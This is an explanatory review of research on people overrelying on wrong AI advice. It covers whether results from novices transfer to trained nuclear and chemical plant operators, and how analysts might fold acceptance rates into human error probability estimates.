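In some experiments, people learn after every answer whether they were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students first answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The chatbot was right on all of the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others.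 Some of the paper's experiments also had a group for whom it was right on two of the four.

In the largest experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint that named the answer without giving reasons. The table shows how many gave up their right answer:

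| Advice on the fifth question | Record on the first four | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, students did not distinguish between a chatbot that had always been right and one that had always been wrong (the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). With feedback, they became much more resistant to the inaccurate chatbot, but two-thirds of them gave up an answer they had been almost certain of on the accurate one's advice. People therefore learn from feedback how reliable an AI has been, which raises overreliance when a usually accurate system makes a mistake.

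Feedback protected students less when they were unsure of their answers. In an earlier experiment, students had little confidence in their answer to the last question, and the chatbot argued against it whether or not it was right. The chatbot persuaded 61% of them, even though it had already made four errors and they had received feedback on each. In a separate experiment without feedback, it persuaded 89%.

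Feedback can also make people react more strongly to advice. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021), 1,511 people estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating, first alone and then after seeing a model's estimate. Some then learned what the couple had decided. This feedback made people move further toward the model's estimates, but it improved their accuracy only slightly, and the improvement was significant in only one of the two experiments.

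One reason is that people with feedback more often overshot the model's estimate, for example by going from 40% to 75% when the model estimated 60%. Overshooting rose from 8% to 21% of estimates, while moving away from the model rose from 3% to 7%. Overshooting may be a natural response to feedback that shows only yes-or-no outcomes. People were also more likely to go against the model if following it had made an earlier estimate worse.

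A person's readiness to accept advice can change during a session. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, higher trust ratings were followed by more acceptance of wrong advice on the next problem, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 across trust levels. These figures pool all participants, so they reflect differences between trusting and skeptical people as well as changes within each person.

### Whether some people are overreliers

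Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups, "overreliers" and "not-overreliers", according to how much bad advice they accepted. They did not report an average rate for each group. In the second experiment, a person's group in the first 10 minutes predicted their group in the last 10, both with and without clocks. Judging from the test results, roughly two-thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with the half expected by chance.

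Swaroop and colleagues take this as evidence of an underlying trait. The experiment shows a habit that lasts for 20 minutes, but nobody came back another day or tried a different task. Some of the stability may also come from the interface, since each person kept the same one throughout. In the first experiment, people's behavior in an opening block without clocks did not predict what they did later, although that test included only 41 people.

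Not-overreliers were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without AI, while overreliers were not. This is partly true by definition, because accepting bad advice lowers accuracy, but the pattern was much the same when the researchers formed the groups from the first half of the session and measured accuracy in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, overreliers were right 55% of the time when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Not-overreliers were about equally accurate either way, and faster when the advice came first.

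Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify people who overrely on AI. Swaroop and colleagues tested the "Big Five" traits, such as neuroticism and agreeableness, along with need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking) and how well people thought they performed under time pressure. None was statistically significantly related to overreliance, though a few came close. The questionnaires were very short, which makes weak relationships hard to detect. Results for need for cognition conflict between studies. Students with the highest need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but people high in this trait accepted more wrong advice than others in the meal experiment.

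Individual rates always vary somewhat by chance, because each person sees only a few wrong recommendations. If everyone has the same probability p of accepting wrong advice and sees n wrong recommendations, the standard deviation of their observed rates will be:

Standard deviation from chance = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the loan experiment by Jakubik and colleagues, people who were shown which features influenced the model accepted 62.5% of wrong advice on average, with a standard deviation of 23.8 points. Each person saw only four wrong recommendations, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 24 points even if everyone were equally prone to overreliance. These figures are therefore no evidence that some people were more prone to it than others.

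Skitka's flight simulation provides better evidence that people differ. If every student had had the same 65% chance of following each of the six wrong instructions, about 8% would have followed all six, but 23% did. The alien experiment also suggests that people differ. When advice came first, individual rates had a standard deviation of about 27 points, judging by the published margins of error. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 20 points without clocks and 14 with them.

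### What an average hides

If 50 people each see 10 wrong recommendations and accept half of them overall, everyone may have a 50% chance of accepting each one, or 25 people may accept 90% and the other 25 accept 10%.

| | Everyone accepts 50% | Half accept 90%, half accept 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of individual rates | 16 points | 41 points |
| Standard error of the average | 2.2 points | 5.8 points |
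| 95% interval for the average | 46% to 54% | 39% to 61% |
| Chance that a given person accepts three wrong recommendations in a row | 12.5% | 36.5% |

Nobody in the divided group behaves like the average. The average is also much less certain, because a different sample might happen to contain more people of one kind. An analyst who treats the 500 decisions as independent will get the narrower interval in both cases. The correct variance is larger by a factor of:

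1 + (n − 1) × share of the variance that comes from differences between people

In the divided group that share is 64%, so the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.64, or about 6.8. The 500 decisions therefore carry only as much information as about 74 independent ones. Giving each person 100 wrong recommendations instead of 10 would reduce the standard error only from 5.8 to 5.7 points. Recruiting 200 people instead of 50 would halve it. In their comparisons at low and high trust, Srinivasan and Thomason accounted for the dependence between one person's decisions with a clustered bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole participants rather than single decisions.

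Averaging across people can also understate the share of wrong recommendations accepted, if those who overrely work faster. Overreliers in the alien experiment tended to be quicker, so they treated more aliens in the same time. Suppose half the participants accept 90% of wrong advice and each see 30 wrong recommendations in a shift, while the other half accept 10% and each see 15. The average person's rate is 50%, but the share of all wrong recommendations accepted is (27 + 1.5) / 45, or 63%. Swaroop and colleagues reported the average across people. The share of all wrong recommendations is the better guide to how many AI errors are accepted in a workplace where fast workers take on more cases.

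## Whether results from novices hold for trained operators

Most overreliance rates come from people with no training in the task. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and only about half of the 22 acknowledge the limits of testing novices. Nuclear and chemical plant operators, by contrast, know their equipment, practice for emergencies and work with colleagues.

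Results from novices could transfer to trained operators fully or only in part. If the absolute rate transfers, operators accept 60% of wrong advice whenever novices do. If only the ratio transfers, operators might accept 30%, but a design that halves the novices' rate would also halve theirs. If only the direction transfers, the design would lower both rates, perhaps by very different amounts. An analyst who applies a published novice rate to operators assumes that the absolute rate transfers, while a designer choosing between two interfaces needs only the direction to transfer.

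The absolute rate of accepting wrong advice is the result least likely to transfer from novices to trained operators. The two groups will have the same rate only if they are equally likely to make the AI's mistakes on their own and equally ready to switch to its advice, or if the differences cancel out. Because training is meant to make unaided mistakes rarer, matching rates would be something of a coincidence.

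### What differs in safety-critical work

Training and knowledge of the system should lower the rate of overreliance, because operators will more often know the right answer. The experienced quiz teams in Gor and colleagues' tournaments almost never gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one. But experience can also make people rely on a system more. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Watkins, Grasso and colleagues cite research in which experienced operators tended to trust and rely on well-designed automation more. Watkins and colleagues also expect excessive trust to become more of a problem as operators get used to a system.

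Operators are accountable for their mistakes, which should make them check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, though these pilots may have been more careful in general. Accountability could also have the opposite effect, because operators may find it easier to defend following the advice of a system their organization has approved than overriding it. This is a conjecture, and the effect probably depends on how the organization treats people who wrongly override the system.

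Colleagues who check a decision should reduce overreliance, as second opinions did in Lu and colleagues' experiments. But a colleague who has seen the same wrong recommendation may agree with it, which would make the mistake look more convincing.

Other instruments should also lower the rate at which operators accept wrong advice, because they let operators catch an error without already knowing the answer. But operators have to check them, and the students in Skitka's flight simulation followed most of the wrong instructions despite having reliable gauges. Checking takes more effort in a real control room, which may have over 8,000 displays and controls, according to Watkins and colleagues.

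A good system is rarely wrong, and this is the difference most likely to raise the overreliance rate. In most overreliance experiments, between an eighth and a half of the advice is wrong. Watkins and colleagues note that much of the research on trust in automation also uses systems of moderate or low reliability, which nuclear plants are unlikely to have. Someone who has seen a thousand correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with feedback, a record of just four correct answers was enough to make most students give up a right answer they were confident in.

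Studying rare errors also requires many participants. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and each participant sees 100, researchers need 1,000 participants to observe about 100 responses to wrong advice.

### Students and former operators in nuclear simulators

The NRC reviews control room designs, but much of its human factors guidance comes from research in other fields, such as aviation and defense. Operating crews are expensive and hard to recruit for experiments. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) trained university students to play the part of reactor operators instead.

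The students used simplified control panels to check the state of a control, watch an instrument for changes, or open and shut valves and other equipment. Each task required them to follow a rule or use a practiced skill. The researchers left out tasks that depend on understanding how a plant works, because students lack that knowledge. This limits what the experiments can show about overreliance, since an operator may need that knowledge to notice that an AI has misdiagnosed a fault.

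The NRC program later tested formerly licensed operators too. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared 71 students with 18 of these operators on the same touchscreen simulator and another 30 on a full-sized analog one. The comparison tested an approach called "equal but different", in which researchers make the task simpler for students than it would be in a real plant so that students experience about the same workload as operators.

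On the touchscreen simulator, students and operators gave similar ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. Their heart-rate variability, brain activity and blood flow in the brain did not differ significantly either. On a second, more detailed questionnaire, operators reported significantly less demand than students on a few scales, including those for judging positions and quantities.

These results are limited evidence that students and operators respond alike. With only 18 operators, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The researchers had also simplified the task to equalize workload, so a match shows that the simplification worked, not that the two groups respond alike to the same task.

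The setting made a bigger difference than expertise, and even among operators, results from one simulator did not carry over to the other. Only one of the 18 operators on the touchscreen simulator gave an overall workload rating that counted as high, compared with 12 of the 30 on the analog simulator. The analog group also followed a longer and more realistic procedure.

Lin and colleagues measured workload, not how people responded to wrong advice. Two people who find a task equally demanding can still differ in whether they notice an error.

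### Novices with automation that was sometimes wrong

One experiment by Watkins and colleagues comes closer to measuring overreliance. Thirty-one people with no experience of nuclear plants worked twice through a 45-step emergency procedure. At each step, the automation gave an assessment or a suggestion, such as whether a valve was shut, and the participant approved or rejected it. The automation was wrong on six steps. The researchers had told participants that it was highly reliable but not perfect. Two members of the research team played the rest of the crew from a script.

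Watkins and colleagues report that participants' dependence on the automation averaged 94% for checking tasks and 97% for changes in power. For both tasks, the researchers calculated dependence as the share of all decisions that were correct. Rejecting wrong advice therefore raised the score, so these averages are not overreliance rates.

The figures do set an upper limit on overreliance. Participants judged 20 suggested rates of power change in each run and had to reject any above 50 megawatts per minute. Two of the 20 were above the limit. Participants were right 97.3% of the time, so they made about 0.53 mistakes per run. If every mistake had been an acceptance of a bad suggestion:

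Highest possible overreliance rate = share of decisions wrong × number of decisions / number of wrong suggestions = 2.7% × 20 / 2 = 27%

The same calculation for the 17 checking steps, two of which came with wrong advice, gives an upper limit of 47%. The true rates could be much lower, because some of the mistakes were probably rejections of correct advice. The power-change limit also comes from an unusually easy check, since participants only had to compare a number with 50.

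In one of the two runs, people who had said beforehand that they expected automation to perform very well accepted more of the excessive rates (correlation 0.47). This relationship did not appear in the other run, and the researchers tested so many correlations that it may be a coincidence.

No operators took part in this experiment. Watkins and colleagues say further work has to test whether novices' trust in automation predicts experienced operators' trust.

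### Errors by students and licensed operators

Idaho National Laboratory's Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) compares how often students and operators make mistakes. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) compares SHEEP's results with HuREX, a set of data that the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute collected from operators' training sessions.

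SHEEP tested 36 nuclear engineering students and 36 licensed operators from Korean plants. Each participant worked alone on one of two simplified simulators, either Rancor or the Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS), which has more complicated systems and procedures. HuREX covers crews of licensed operators in full simulators of their own control rooms.

An error could be either leaving out a task or doing it wrongly. The table combines the two and gives errors as a share of all opportunities to make one:

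| Task | Students, Rancor | Operators, Rancor | Students, CNS | Operators, CNS | Crews, full simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.94% | 0.65% | 0.95% | 0.30% | 0.59% |
| Reading an indicator | 0.4% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Simple control, such as closing a valve | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Moving between steps of a procedure | 0.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| Continuous control of a changing system | 50% | 35% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
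| Identifying the plant's overall state | – | – | 30% | 0% | 0.5% |

(The crews' figure for moving between steps comes from older analog control rooms and only 71 opportunities.)

Students made errors about 1.5 times as often as operators on Rancor and 3.2 times as often on CNS, so no single factor converts students' error rates to operators'. The gap also depended on the task. Students were almost as reliable as operators at simple controls, but they made nine errors in 30 attempts to identify the plant's overall state, while operators made none. On Rancor, operators made more mistakes than students when moving between steps of a procedure, though the numbers were small (15 versus nine).

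Error rates also depended on the simulator. Licensed operators made errors in 35% of continuous control tasks on Rancor, but in 0.8% on CNS and 5.2% in full simulators. Recruiting experts therefore does not make a simplified experiment realistic. Park and colleagues describe SHEEP as a complement to full simulators, not a replacement.

These are mistakes in carrying out procedures, and the participants had no AI advice to accept or reject. But if error rates for the same type of task vary this much between groups and simulators, analysts have little reason to expect an overreliance rate to be more stable.

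### Automation and correcting mistakes

Park and colleagues also compared automatic and manual controls during the startup of a simulated reactor. Students were about four times as likely to make an error on automated tasks as on manual ones, though the difference was significant only at the 90% level. Many stopped watching the core temperature while the automation increased the reactor's power, even though the reactor would shut down if the temperature rose above 399°C. This lapse is closer to an omission error than to accepting wrong advice.

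For operators, the estimated increase was 1.7 times and not statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may prevent the problem, but the data do not establish this. The researchers did not test whether the increase differed between the two groups, and the operators' estimate was in the same direction as the students', so the results would also fit an effect that is present in operators but smaller than in students.

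Operators corrected a larger share of their own errors than students did. On Rancor, operators corrected 12 of 52 errors and students six of 68. On CNS, operators corrected three of 27 and students none of 82. All three CNS corrections came when the procedure led the operator back to the same task or a related one, so the procedure may have contributed more to them than the operator's skill did.

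The HuREX data give some idea of how much colleagues help. In digital control rooms, where crew members could point out one another's mistakes, crews corrected 65 of 251 errors (26%). They did best when someone had misread or misreported information, correcting 15 of 27 such errors, while operators working alone on CNS corrected one of 12. For errors in using the controls, crews did hardly any better than lone operators (10 of 77 against one of nine). The simulators also differed, so colleagues may not explain the whole difference.

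A crew may find it harder to catch an operator's error when it comes from accepting wrong AI advice. If an operator closes the wrong valve, a colleague can catch the mistake by comparing the action with the written procedure. This check can miss an AI's misdiagnosis of a fault, because the crew may choose the wrong procedure and then follow it correctly.

### AI support in a simulated chemical plant

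Some control-room experiments do include advice from an AI. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant. The paper calls them junior process engineers, but they were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process. Their average age was 25.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23. The first group had a basic alarm system. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had both plus AI support. Each participant dealt with three equipment failures, the last of which set off a flood of alarms.

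Filtering the alarms significantly reduced errors during the flood, but not in the two easier scenarios. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen had little effect on outcomes. So the benefit of a support system can depend heavily on the situation, even when similar participants use the same simulator.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without AI support on the same simulated plant, with 47 participants in total. The AI identified the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before an alarm sounded, and recommended what to do, including an exact setting for some controls.

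The system checked these settings before showing them. One model produced an exact value, and a second model, based on expert knowledge, calculated an acceptable range. If the value fell outside the range, participants saw only the range. This check keeps some wrong advice from reaching the operator, which most overreliance experiments do not try to do. The errors that still get through are those the second model missed, and they may be harder than average for people to notice.

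The AI support improved performance and reduced workload, but Abbas and colleagues warn that it might also make people less aware of the situation and too dependent on the system. Their scenarios could not show how often people would accept wrong advice, because the faults were in the plant's equipment and not in the AI. Following the recommended settings exactly led to the best recovery, so a participant who accepted every recommendation without thinking would have performed very well.

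Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a system that helped people identify abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. The system reduced errors by 25%, but the 32 participants were again students, with backgrounds similar to those of new operators. Experiments like these are good evidence that useful advice helps people who are new to a control room, but much weaker evidence about what experienced operators do when the advice is wrong.

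### Wrong scores in child-welfare work

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) comes closest to a natural experiment on professionals. It examines call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A model gave them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong.

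The researchers could compare the scores that screeners saw with the ones the model should have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were responsible for the decisions and did not know that anyone would later study their response to the errors.

This contrasts with Green and Chen's finding that laypeople did not rely less on a model where it performed worse. Expertise may explain the difference, but the kind of error may matter just as much. The screeners had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a score based on faulty data could be easy to spot. Green and Chen's participants judged predictions about strangers from short profiles, and even an expert might not have known which predictions would turn out to be wrong.

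The study shows that screeners resisted wrong scores more than correct ones, but it doesn't show that they rarely accepted wrong ones. It also counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have produced, whether or not it correctly predicted what would happen to the child.

*Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, pooled studies of more than 300 medical professionals and found that they more often went wrong by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice.

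### How far the results are likely to transfer

The main argument for applying novice results to trained operators is that experts use the same shortcuts as everyone else. Mosier and colleagues found automation bias in professional pilots, and in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when they trusted the AI more. Checking takes time and effort for experts too, so a display that makes errors easier to see should also help them, and time pressure should make them check less.

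Effects that depend on knowledge are less likely to transfer to trained operators. Example photographs of similar birds made novices more likely to accept a wrong identification, but an ornithologist might use them to spot the mistake. Asking people to answer before they see the advice may help experts more than novices, because experts will more often start with the right answer. Skill also affected the results of the tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated.

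The rate at which novices accept wrong advice is a reasonable upper limit for trained operators when training helps people recognize the mistakes, but it is not a safe limit in general. Participants who see wrong advice every few minutes have a reason to stay suspicious, while an operator whose system has worked for years does not. If this effect is larger than the benefit of training, operators will accept more wrong advice than novices in an experiment.

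A direct test would give novices and licensed operators the same recommendations, including some wrong ones, and record what each person would have done without them. None of the nuclear or chemical-plant experiments did this, perhaps because of the sample size required. If novices accepted 40% of wrong advice and operators accepted 25%, researchers would need about 150 responses to wrong advice from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or more if responses from the same person tend to be alike.

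With 36 operators, as in SHEEP, each would have to see at least five wrong recommendations. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, that would mean about 500 recommendations per operator. Researchers could shorten the experiment by making the AI wrong more often, but operators would then have more reason to check its advice than they do at work.

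## Using an experimental rate to estimate operator error

An analyst who has no overreliance rate for trained operators may want to borrow one from novices. It would be the middle term of this calculation:

Probability of an uncorrected error = P(advice is wrong) × P(operator accepts it, if it is wrong) × P(no later check catches it, if the operator accepts it)

The middle term is a human error probability (HEP) that applies only when the advice is wrong, whereas an ordinary HEP applies every time the task comes up. Shin and Kim (2026) give the example of feed-and-bleed cooling, an emergency method of cooling a reactor by pumping water in and releasing it through valves. The analyst adjusts a standard error probability for the action to fit the working conditions and gets an HEP of 0.08. If an AI advised the operators, the analyst would need one HEP for when its advice is right and another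 for when it is wrong.

The first term, the probability that the AI errs, is often missing too. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri estimate error probabilities for the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in 2019 after software repeatedly pushed its nose down. They leave the probability of AI errors to future work.

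The calculation also leaves out errors operators make by rejecting correct advice. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, rejecting 0.1% of its correct recommendations causes about as many errors as accepting every wrong one.

### Which measure to use

Suppose that an AI gives 1,000 wrong recommendations in a million decisions. Operators with its advice end up with its wrong answer in 500 of those 1,000 cases, and comparable operators without advice would give the same wrong answer in 100. Each measure of overreliance then answers a different question:

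| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many wrong recommendations become decisions? | Raw acceptance rate | 50%, or 500 errors per million decisions |
| How many of these errors did the advice add? | Change from unaided baseline | 40 points, or 400 errors per million |
| How often do operators give way when they disagree with wrong advice? | Switch rate | 44%, or 400 of 900 disagreements |

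The first row gives the total risk from wrong advice, so the raw acceptance rate is the one to use as the middle term. (The 44% assumes that operators who would make the AI's mistake unaided keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.)

Some published figures don't fit any of these questions without more information. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites clinical studies in which doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated guidance 6% to 11% of the time. An analyst can't use that range as the middle term without knowing how many of the cases came with wrong advice.

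### A worked example

The table below shows the number of uncorrected errors per million decisions if the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and operators accept its wrong advice 20%, 50% or 65% of the time. The 20% rate equals the switch rate in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, so using it here assumes that operators never make the AI's mistake unaided. The 65% rate is how often students followed wrong instructions in Skitka's flight simulation.

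Some rows include a second person who checks each decision. This person is assumed to miss 10% of errors when working independently. If whatever misled the operator also misleads the checker, the checker will miss more. A standard way to allow for this comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method published in 1983:

P(checker misses the error, if the operator accepted it) = a + (1 − a) × k

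Here k is the checker's independent miss rate and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). THERP sets a at 0.05 for low dependence, 0.143 for moderate and 0.5 for high.

| Second check | Accepted errors missed | Operator accepts 20% | Operator accepts 50% | Operator accepts 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 500 | 650 |
| Independent | 10% | 20 | 50 | 65 |
| Low dependence | 14.5% | 29 | 73 | 94 |
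| Moderate dependence | 22.9% | 46 | 114 | 149 |
| High dependence | 55% | 110 | 275 | 358 |
| Complete dependence | 100% | 200 | 500 | 650 |

In this example, the assumption about the second check matters more than the choice of overreliance rate. Raising the acceptance rate from 20% to 65% roughly triples the number of errors, while assuming a completely dependent checker instead of an independent one multiplies the number by ten.

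*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) contrasts an AI's 94% accuracy with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. Even the lowest figure in the table is 20 times that rate. However, an accepted error need not cause a failure if other safety systems work.

### How independent a second check is

Two people can fail together without ever speaking to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose half of the AI's errors are obvious and each person accepts 5% of them, while the other half are subtle and each person accepts 95%. The average acceptance rate is 50%, so an analyst who assumed independence would expect two people to accept the same error 25% of the time. They would actually do so 45% of the time:

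½ × (5% × 5%) + ½ × (95% × 95%) = 45%

The dependence values in THERP have little evidence behind them. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that nobody documented a technical basis for the values, and that the original handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

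Yang and Park estimated dependence between actions from students' errors on a simplified nuclear simulator. For eight example pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate came from only 12 to 16 trials, and the student failed at both actions in one or two of them. The estimates are also for one person doing two tasks, and dependence may differ when one person checks another's work.

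Data on real crews show directly how often errors went uncorrected, so they don't require a dependence formula. In the data Park and colleagues analyzed from analog and digital control rooms, crews made a total of nine errors in interpreting the plant's situation and corrected only two. These are the errors most like accepting a wrong diagnosis from an AI. A miss rate of seven in nine would leave about 389 errors per million at 50% acceptance, compared with 50 for the independent checker. With only nine errors, though, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

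Checking one's own work seems less reliable than analysts have assumed. One established method multiplies an error probability by 0.1 when operators review their own work and by 0.5 when an extra crew member is present. But licensed operators working alone on simplified simulators missed more than three-quarters of their own errors, and Park and colleagues suggest the multipliers may need adjusting.

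Working in a team does not necessarily protect against automation bias either. Stein cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. Each member may assume that someone else has checked. For conclusions that matter to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer make an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output. This keeps the advice from influencing the reviewer's first judgment, but the reviewer may still find the same cases difficult that everyone else does.

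### What the NRC's method assumes

Analysts already have standard error probabilities for some related situations. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, divides a task into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. The analyst picks a base error probability for each relevant part and multiplies it by weights for adverse conditions.

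The base probability of error in understanding and deciding is 0.3 if key information is misleading or inaccurate, 0.05 if a source could be unreliable and staff are likely to recognize this, and 0.01 if staff know that a source could be temporarily unreliable. Wrong AI advice could fit any of these descriptions, so the analyst's choice of category can change the result by a factor of 30. The lower values look too low for AI advice, since Skitka's students knew their aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

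Some of the weights concern checking and automation:

| Condition | Detecting | Understanding | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-checking or cross-checking | ×10 | ×1.15 | ×1.15 | ×10 |
| No effective peer-checking or supervision | ×10 | ×1.1 | ×1.1 | ×10 |
| No guidance to seek confirming data when data may mislead | – | ×30 | ×30 | – |
| Unclear division of work between people and automation | – | – | – | ×9 |

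The effect of peer-checking on understanding and deciding, where an operator would accept a wrong diagnosis, is unknown. The 1.1 in the table is a placeholder that the NRC uses when research shows that a condition makes performance worse but provides no figures, so it doesn't mean the effect is small.

The weight of 30 for missing guidance is a better reason to act. It raises the error probability from 0.01 to 0.3 when staff know that a source may be temporarily unreliable but have no guidance for confirming its information. A plant that introduces an AI adviser could specify in its procedures which instrument readings staff should compare with each kind of recommendation.

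The NRC provides no standard figures for how often people later correct an error, and calls it "premature" to do so for a method with such broad uses. An earlier NRC method for trained control-room crews divides some error probabilities by 2 to 20 to allow for correction. These divisors are based on expert judgment and imply that crews fail to correct 5% to 50% of those errors. The 10% in the worked example is within this range, but the crew data above suggest it is too low for errors of interpretation.

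Researchers disagree about how much AI changes the analysis. Bye argues that methods that start from the human role still work, and that AI may not introduce kinds of failure that other automation does not. That may be true, but the probability of a known kind of failure can still be unknown. Shin and Kim propose that as automation increases, analysts should move from calculating HEPs to identifying unsafe control actions, such as opening a valve when it should stay shut. Analysts can find dangers this way without an acceptance rate, but they cannot tell how often those dangers will occur.

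### Why the experimental rate doesn't transfer directly

Wrong advice is far more common in experiments than in the worked example, where the AI is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews and 35% of the law-school questions, which is 160 and 350 times as often. At the worked example's rate, an operator who receives 50 recommendations a day would see about one error every 20 working days.

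Stein calls the tendency to check less when errors are rare "learned carelessness". Participants in most experiments see only a few errors in a single session, so the results cannot show what people do after two years with the same system.

People also differ widely, so an average may not describe a particular control room.

The first two terms of the calculation can also change together. In the earlier example, half of the AI's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and people accept 50% of them on average. If engineers add a filter that removes all the obvious errors, the AI is wrong in 500 cases per million instead of 1,000. People accept 95% of the subtle errors that remain, so they accept 475, barely fewer than the 500 they accepted before the filter. Multiplying by the old acceptance rate would have predicted only 250. An acceptance rate therefore applies only to a particular mix of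 errors, and an analyst can't assume it will stay the same as the AI improves.

### A wide range instead of a single rate

An analyst can still use the experiments to set a starting range for the acceptance rate, then narrow it when better data are available. The starting point could be a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which has an average of 50% and puts 90% of the probability between about 14% and 86%. If 30 operators then each face one wrong recommendation in a simulator and six accept it, the updated estimate is 24%, with a 90% range of about 13% to 36%.

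The starting distribution still contains assumptions. Its average of 50% determines the expected number of errors until operator data are available, and the rate could be above 86% if operators have learned not to check. Asking operators what they would do may not help much. Stein describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, although they had said they would not.

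Uncertainty about the rate also affects how much a second check helps. If two operators have the same unknown acceptance rate, the chance that both accept an error is the average of the squared rate, which is 30% for this distribution. Squaring the average rate gives only 25%. The analyst therefore has to use the whole distribution, not just its average.

### Assuming that operators accept everything

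Operators may accept wrong advice more often than novices do, so a safe upper limit for their acceptance rate is 100%. In the worked example, 100% acceptance gives 1,000 errors per million, only twice as many as 50% acceptance and about 1.5 times as many as 65%. If the plant would be safe enough even with that many errors, the analyst does not need an overreliance rate.

Bye discusses designs that could meet this test, in which the AI has limited inputs and outputs and the safety claim relies on conventional backup systems. The limit still depends on knowing how often the AI is wrong, and it doesn't cover correct advice that operators reject or problems the AI fails to mention. It is also a poor basis for comparing interfaces, because it assumes that none of them helps people catch errors. And it could lead a plant to reject an AI that would have prevented more errors than it caused.

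### Comparing two interfaces

A designer may only need to know which of two interfaces leads people to accept less wrong advice. In the experiment with photographs of meals, making people think before they accepted advice lowered acceptance from 64% to 48%. Suppose that operators would accept 20% with the ordinary interface. The predicted rate with the new one depends on what the analyst assumes will stay the same:

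| What stays the same | Predicted rate for operators |
|---|---|
| The difference of 16 percentage points | 4% |
| The ratio of the odds of acceptance | 11% |
| The ratio of the rates | 15% |

All three calculations fit the novice data perfectly, and the experiment doesn't show which one applies to operators. They also assume that the new interface helps experts at all. The comparison is most useful for choosing which design to test first.

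### Deciding whether to run a simulator study

The experiments can also show when better data would be worth paying for. Suppose a plant can tolerate 300 errors per million decisions and has no second check. In the worked example, the AI would be acceptable if operators accepted 20% of wrong advice but not if they accepted 50%, so the decision depends on an acceptance rate that nobody has measured. If the plant could tolerate 1,000 errors per million, the AI would be acceptable at either rate.

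Bye recommends testing human-AI teams in simulated conditions before deploying them. The NRC already runs a simulator program, partly to fill gaps in the data on dependence between actions and on errors of commission, which include following wrong advice. A simulator study would still have to account for operators expecting something to go wrong because they are being tested.

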